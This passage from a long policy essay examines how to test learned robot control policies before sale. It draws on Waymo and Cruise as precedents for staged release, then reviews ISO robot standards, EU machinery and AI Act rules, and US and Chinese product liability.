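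Waymo has also published its results in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but other researchers can check it against crash reports to regulators. Deaths are still too rare to compare, since fewer than one death would be expected over that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers.

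Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, shows how the same approach can fail. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over is sensible, so the car drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

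The Cruise accident can be used to argue for either early release or testing first. Supporters of early release can argue that nobody would have thought to test for a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle. Advocates of testing can reply that someone could have put a dummy under a car and checked whether the car drove off. The combination of events was rare, but the car lacked a simple rule against driving away from a person who may be trapped. Cruise lost its permits over its dealings with regulators as well as the crash, which matters because staged release depends on honest reports about what went wrong.

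Waymo also ran into unexpected problems despite expanding gradually. After it moved into Austin, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, with children nearby, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. The local school district reported further violations even after Waymo said it had updated the cars.

The comparison with robots fails in several ways. A car has one task, and there are long records of how often human drivers crash. No such baseline exists for tidying a bedroom, much less for every chore a family might think of. Waymo owns its cars, chooses the streets and can withdraw the whole fleet overnight, whereas a household robot may belong to the family that uses it and work in private. A street crash attracts witnesses and the police, but a family may never report that a robot bruised a toddler. Driving safely in Phoenix is also reasonable evidence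 that a Waymo car will drive safely in Los Angeles, while folding a thousand towels is almost no evidence that a robot can safely help someone out of the bath.

Robots have some advantages over self-driving cars, since they can be light and slow and can stop safely more often than a car on a motorway can. But Erikk Cass of iMerit, whom Koetsier quotes, thinks that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving companies in their systems for learning from failures. Even if his commercial interest biases that estimate, a robot maker that cites Waymo as a precedent should be able to match Waymo's reporting.

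### A test for each widening

An intermediate position keeps the stages but requires the robot to pass a test matched to the new conditions before each one begins. Failures from the current stage help the maker design the next test, which addresses the complaint that laboratory testers cannot foresee what homes contain. For a robot like NEO, the sequence might include these steps.

| Widening | New conditions | Matched test |
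|---|---|---|
| From staff homes to customers' homes | Untrained users, unfamiliar rooms | Trials in unseen homes with ordinary users |
| Homes with children | Small, fast people at floor level | Child-sized dummies among clutter, in dim light |
| Cooking | Heat, knives and spills | Count of hazardous outcomes, including stops while holding a hot pan |
| Less human supervision | No help from outside | Same tasks with the connection cut |
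| Retrained model | Possible loss of earlier abilities | Earlier tests on fresh scenes, plus known failures |

Adding robots also widens a release, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a maker has shown that hazardous failures occur less than once in 10,000 tasks. If each robot does 50 tasks a day, 20 robots could still have up to nine hazardous failures in three months, and 1,000 robots could have up to 450. Someone may reasonably accept up to nine failures if the robots are gentle and closely supervised, but reject a release that could cause 450.

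This version of the sixth premise is easier to defend than a demand for complete testing before any use. It requires only modest evidence for a supervised trial but a great deal for a robot that works alone among children. Most of the testing is then done before the stages that expose people who did not choose the risk. Records from the previous stage also show which conditions occur together, so testers can more easily select the combined changes that single-factor tests miss.

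Supporters of faster release would still object that the tests will lag behind the technology. If every retrained model has to repeat them, a company may ship fewer improvements, including fixes for dangerous faults. They would also say that a matched test is partly guesswork until robots have operated in the new conditions, so the first families with children will be part of an experiment even if the maker has tested the robot with dummies. A small company might also be unable to afford five such tests, even if it could afford one.

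Those who want more testing first would object that even the earliest stage in a customer's home puts guests at risk, and that a lack of accidents there may be due more to the small number of robots than to their safety. They would also ask who decides when a robot's use has expanded enough to count as a new stage. A company could describe a retrained policy as a minor update, or describe cooking as a new recipe rather than a new kind of task. Staged release therefore needs someone other than the maker to set the thresholds and see the failures. Its supporters disagree about whether customers and insurers could do this or only a regulator can.

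## What standards and law require before a robot is sold

Regulators already control the sale of many machines, from lifts to medical devices, but none of the standards and laws discussed here explicitly requires a maker to test a learned policy under several changed conditions at once. European Union law comes closest because, from August 2028, it will require some AI systems in machinery to be robust. However, that requirement may cover a robot's safeguards but not the policy that moves its arms.

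Committees of engineers write standards, and a company can usually choose whether to follow them. A law binds every seller but tends to be vague about how safe a product must be. The EU connects the two through harmonised standards. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has recognised, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Industrial robots and robots that balance

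The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation, including the gripper, fences and nearby equipment. According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, the 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years. It added explicit requirements for functional safety, collaborative robots and cybersecurity.

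A maker that follows ISO 10218 has to identify the hazards and show that protective measures control them. For an arm that stops when someone approaches, the evidence would include the stopping distance and the reliability of the circuit that triggers the stop. The maker does not have to show that the arm picks up the right part in dim light, so a robot with a very brittle policy could comply.

The standard covers humanoids only in part. Akshay Chalana, commenting on an article in The Robot Report, says the standard counts arms on a mobile platform as industrial robots but doesn't govern the hazards of moving around. An ISO proposal for a new standard describes the same gap and adds that ISO 13482, the standard for robots that serve people, excludes industrial workplaces.

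The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would fill this gap for robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that bar the public or restrict public access. It does not cover household robots, robots steered only by a human operator, or dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A committee was still reviewing the draft in mid-2026, and Mint reports that the ISO panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

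The draft's scope includes all significant hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, which is broad enough to cover a fall caused by a policy making the robot lean too far over a shelf. But the scope doesn't mention testing learned policies, and a manufacturer might address the hazard with a separate controller that limits the robot's posture. For now, a warehouse that buys a humanoid to work without a barrier cannot ask for a certificate to a published ISO standard on balancing robots.

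### Service robots

ISO 13482 is more relevant to homes. The current edition, ISO (2014), applies to personal care robots and has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. BSI, the British standards body, says this clause sets requirements to make incorrect decisions less likely. ISO 13482 therefore covers some of a robot's decisions, as well as the mechanisms that stop it.

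A revised edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting formal approval in mid-2026. An earlier draft, from 2024, has about 17 pages on the required performance of safety functions, eight on hazards from the robot's motion and one on autonomous decisions. It covers autonomous decisions and environmental conditions in separate clauses, each with its own section on verification. A maker could check each clause separately and never test the robot's decisions in a changed environment, unless its own risk assessment called for that.

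Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, makes a broader criticism in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that the update covers hazards, risk assessment and scenarios of use, but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. This criticism is fairer for learned policies than for mechanical safety, where it seems too harsh because the 2024 draft contains performance requirements for safety functions and an example method for evaluating braking distance. ISO also leaves enforcement to governments.

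A technical report, ISO (2020), describes test methods for the 2014 edition. The maker chooses which ones to use, based on its own risk assessment. Most of them measure physical properties such as surface temperature, collision injuries and stability on slopes. A short section on the reliability of autonomous decisions contains only one test, which checks whether the robot identifies objects correctly. Another test in the report, which cuts the connection to a wireless control device, would be useful for a robot like NEO that sometimes has a remote operator.

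The same report includes an endurance test that combines vibration with changes in temperature and humidity. Engineers therefore already test hardware under combined conditions, and testing policies this way would extend a familiar practice. However, ISO warned in 2020 that nobody had yet evaluated the methods broadly. Too few facilities existed for a formal round robin, in which several laboratories run the same test and compare results.

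| Standard | Robots covered | Status | Does it test the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial | Revised in 2025 | No, it concerns protective measures |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Draft, expected by mid-2028 | No such test in its scope |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care; the revision covers many non-medical service robots, with exceptions such as cleaning robots and drones | 2014 edition, with a revision in approval in mid-2026 | Partly, in a clause on autonomous decisions |
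| ISO/TR 23482-1 | Personal care | Guidance since 2020 | One optional test of object identification |

A maker may still have an indirect duty to test its learned policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a maker has to show conformity for the whole system in its operating conditions, and that evidence about a learned policy or a safety filter covers only one component. If the risk assessment for a kitchen robot finds that evening light and a tilted camera could together cause a dangerous movement, the maker has to address that risk. But the maker writes the assessment, and one that overlooks this combination will not lead to a test of it.

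### The Machinery Regulation

EU law treats most robots as machinery. The Machinery Directive of 2006 covers those that go on sale before 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. Under both laws, the maker assesses the risks, meets a list of essential health and safety requirements, keeps the evidence in a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. For most machines, the maker can do all this without an outside inspector.

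As an exception, the new regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether the maker sells them separately or builds them into a machine. The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded, and let people correct the machine at any time.

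If an autonomous machine's safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the maker tested it. An inspector could therefore ask why a home robot's file contains no trials in dim light. The regulation does not specify which conditions to test or what failure rate is acceptable.

The independent assessment applies only to machine learning that performs a safety function. That includes a neural network that detects people and stops the robot, but normally not a VLA that loads the dishwasher. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". Most of the policies described so far learn during training and then stay fixed until the developer updates them. If the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, even the network that detects people might not need an independent assessment.

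Some home robots might fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a maker might argue that a humanoid with Wi-Fi is one of these. The maker would still have to meet the safety requirements in the radio rules, but not the regulation's provisions on self-evolving systems. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 appears to treat service robots as machinery, because it has annexes linking its clauses to both the directive and the new regulation.

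### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to imposing a legal duty to test for robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Under Article 9, developers must test a system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. Article 10 requires their data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system.

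Testing a kitchen robot in varied light and clutter would fit these duties, but they don't explicitly require testing such changes in combination. The developer also proposes the thresholds. A company could set the threshold at 90% success in each condition separately, and an assessor would have to decide whether that was appropriate.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed how these duties apply to robots. It delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, in force by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's duties on testing, data, robustness,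 monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

This should leave manufacturers with one assessment instead of two. EUROGIP notes that the EU says it aims to reorganise the duties, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. No harmonised standard on AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until one does, manufacturers can rely on standards that the EU recognises under the AI Act, but the EU cites delays in preparing those standards as a reason for postponing the rules.

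### Whether a robot's policy counts as high-risk

The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself.

The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. A system that serves only convenience or automation no longer counts, unless its failure "would endanger health and safety". A policy for household chores appears to meet that test if it could drive a robot arm into someone's face.

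The second condition is harder to apply. A robot may need an independent assessment under the Machinery Regulation because it detects people with machine learning, but that assessment covers only the detection system. Lawyers could argue either that this makes the robot's policy high-risk too, or that each system is high-risk only if it needs an assessment itself. If the robot detects people with a simple laser scanner, it may not need an independent assessment, and the AI duties would then probably not apply to its policy. Under the Omnibus, an assessment required only because of radio interference does not make a product high-risk.

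On the narrower reading, the law would require the safeguard to be robust but leave the robot's control policy to the manufacturer's general risk assessment. That is reasonable for a robot arm that a reliable scanner can stop, but much less reasonable for a robot that lifts people or handles bleach.

The Omnibus also adds Article 60a, which lets EU countries permit developers to test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before sale, if the developer agrees a testing plan with an authority. Qualified people must oversee the trial, participants must give informed consent, and the developer must protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. These rules would address some of the concerns about guests and care-home residents, but only in countries that adopt such a scheme.

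Robot models first sold before the new duties begin could be exempt from them. The AI Act exempts a high-risk system if the developer sold even one unit of the same model before the deadline, as long as the design does not change significantly afterwards. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will write the same exemption into the machinery rules. If it does, retraining a robot's policy could end the exemption, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

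### The United States

American law generally lets a company sell a new consumer product without safety approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards and seek recalls. Companies must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, normally within 24 hours of learning about it. A home humanoid with Wi-Fi does need certification from the Federal Communications Commission before sale, but that certification concerns its radio signals, so the robot could be sold without anyone checking what its arms do in dim light.

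In workplaces, most of the duty falls on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The agency that enforces it has no standard specifically for robots, although its general rules on machine guards apply. A warehouse might therefore protect itself by demanding evidence from a robot's maker, but a family has little power to do so.

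Liability fills part of this gap. A product-liability litigator writing on Mondaq sees "no coherent U.S. regulatory framework" for home humanoids and expects injured people to use three kinds of claim:

- **Design defect:** the product is unreasonably dangerous as designed.
- **Manufacturing defect:** something went wrong in production, such as a faulty sensor.
- **Failure to warn:** the maker did not adequately explain a danger or limitation.

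Many current robot policies stay fixed between updates, so a court could examine the version that was running at the time of an accident. This may weaken the litigator's doubt that a design-defect claim fits a robot whose neural network keeps changing through use. Robustness research could also help an injured person argue that a safer design was available. If a tilted camera made a robot's arm hit someone, experts could point to published training methods that make policies much less sensitive to camera changes.

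According to the article, failure to warn is currently the easiest claim to bring. A maker might have to tell buyers that its robot can misinterpret commands or fail to distinguish a child from an adult. The maker needs to know the robot's weaknesses to give a useful warning, so it has a reason to test. However, a record that the maker knew about a weakness and sold the robot anyway could count heavily against it in court, which may make some companies reluctant to test.

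It may also be hard to establish who should pay, because a robot's body, AI model and final assembly can come from different companies, and the owner may have given an ambiguous order. According to Mondaq, many insurance policies do not specify whether they cover injuries from an AI-driven robot. Insurers could require test results before offering cover, but the litigator thinks most companies will assume their existing policies are enough until the first large court awards.

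### China

China marks compulsory national standards GB and recommended ones GB/T. Its Product Quality Law requires products that could endanger people to meet the applicable national or industry safety standards. If no such standard exists, the product must still protect health and safety.

In early 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry released a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The framework organises existing and planned standards and is not itself a test that robots must pass. Its effect on sales will depend on the individual standards and on whether the government makes any of them compulsory. Even a recommended standard can affect sales if a large buyer writes it into a contract.

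Chinese producers are also liable for injuries caused by defects in their products. A producer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. That defence would be hard to use for a robot's sensitivity to camera position or lighting, since researchers have published so much about both.

### One home humanoid in three markets

Suppose a company sells a home humanoid with Wi-Fi, a VLA for chores and a separate neural network that detects people and stops the robot. Suppose also that the robot counts as machinery in the EU. The table for this robot leaves out batteries, privacy and cybersecurity.

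| Market | Evidence the maker needs before sale | Must it test the policy under changed conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, December 2026 | Risk assessment, technical file and declaration of conformity | Only if the risk assessment calls for it |
| EU, from 20 January 2027 | The same, plus an independent assessment of the detector if it counts as self-evolving | Only if the risk assessment calls for it |
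| EU, from 2 August 2028 | The same, plus evidence of accuracy and robustness for high-risk AI | Yes, if the policy counts as high-risk |
| United States | Radio certification, but no general safety approval | No, though the results could matter in court |
| China | Radio approval, proof of quality inspection and compliance with applicable safety standards | Only if an applicable standard or the general safety duty calls for it |

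A single set of tests that counts hazardous outcomes under realistic combinations of conditions would strengthen the technical file in Europe, support the maker's warnings in the United States and help show in China that the robot meets the general duty of safety. A company that sells worldwide may therefore run such tests voluntarily, but one that sells only in the United States has less reason to.

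European liability law is also becoming stricter. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. If a maker breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court presumes a defect. A maker can also be liable for a fault it later introduces through an update.

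### Proposals for reform and the risk of fixing the wrong test

Perlo and colleagues compared American, British and EU policies and concluded that the rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover the full range of risks from embodied AI. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability rules, and plans for the economic and social effects of these machines.

Certification would make the most difference in the United States, where a home humanoid needs no general safety approval. The EU already has independent assessors, so the Commission could achieve much of the same by clarifying that the new machinery rules apply to any policy whose failure could injure someone. Clearer liability rules would help injured people identify the responsible company, but they work mainly after an injury, and a small company might be unable to pay.

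One objection to compulsory tests is that governments may choose the wrong ones. If a regulator had required a 95% success rate on LIBERO, many recent policies would have passed, and developers would have had a legal reason to keep improving a score that is a poor measure of safety. Requiring tests on a fixed list of lighting and camera changes could have the same effect.

Rules can also take a long time to correct. ISO is only now replacing its 2014 standard for personal care robots, and *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. The EU's experience also supports the objection. It passed the AI Act before the supporting standards were ready, found compliance more burdensome than expected, and then had to postpone the rules.

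Supporters of regulation can reply that a law could set duties for the maker without naming a benchmark. It could require the maker to state where the robot may work, test it on new scenes that combine conditions found there, count hazardous outcomes separately and report every test attempt. Those duties would still make sense when better simulators or new kinds of robot control policy appear, and technical bodies could update the detailed methods without a new law.

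This flexibility means somebody still has to decide which combinations to test and how many hazardous outcomes are acceptable. Makers can choose conditions that their robots handle well if the decision is left to them. A regulator would need test facilities, staff who understand learned policies, and data on conditions in real homes. Governments could begin by funding those facilities and requiring makers to report injuries and near misses. They could then set compulsory thresholds, starting with the uses where a bad learned policy is most dangerous, such as lifting people.
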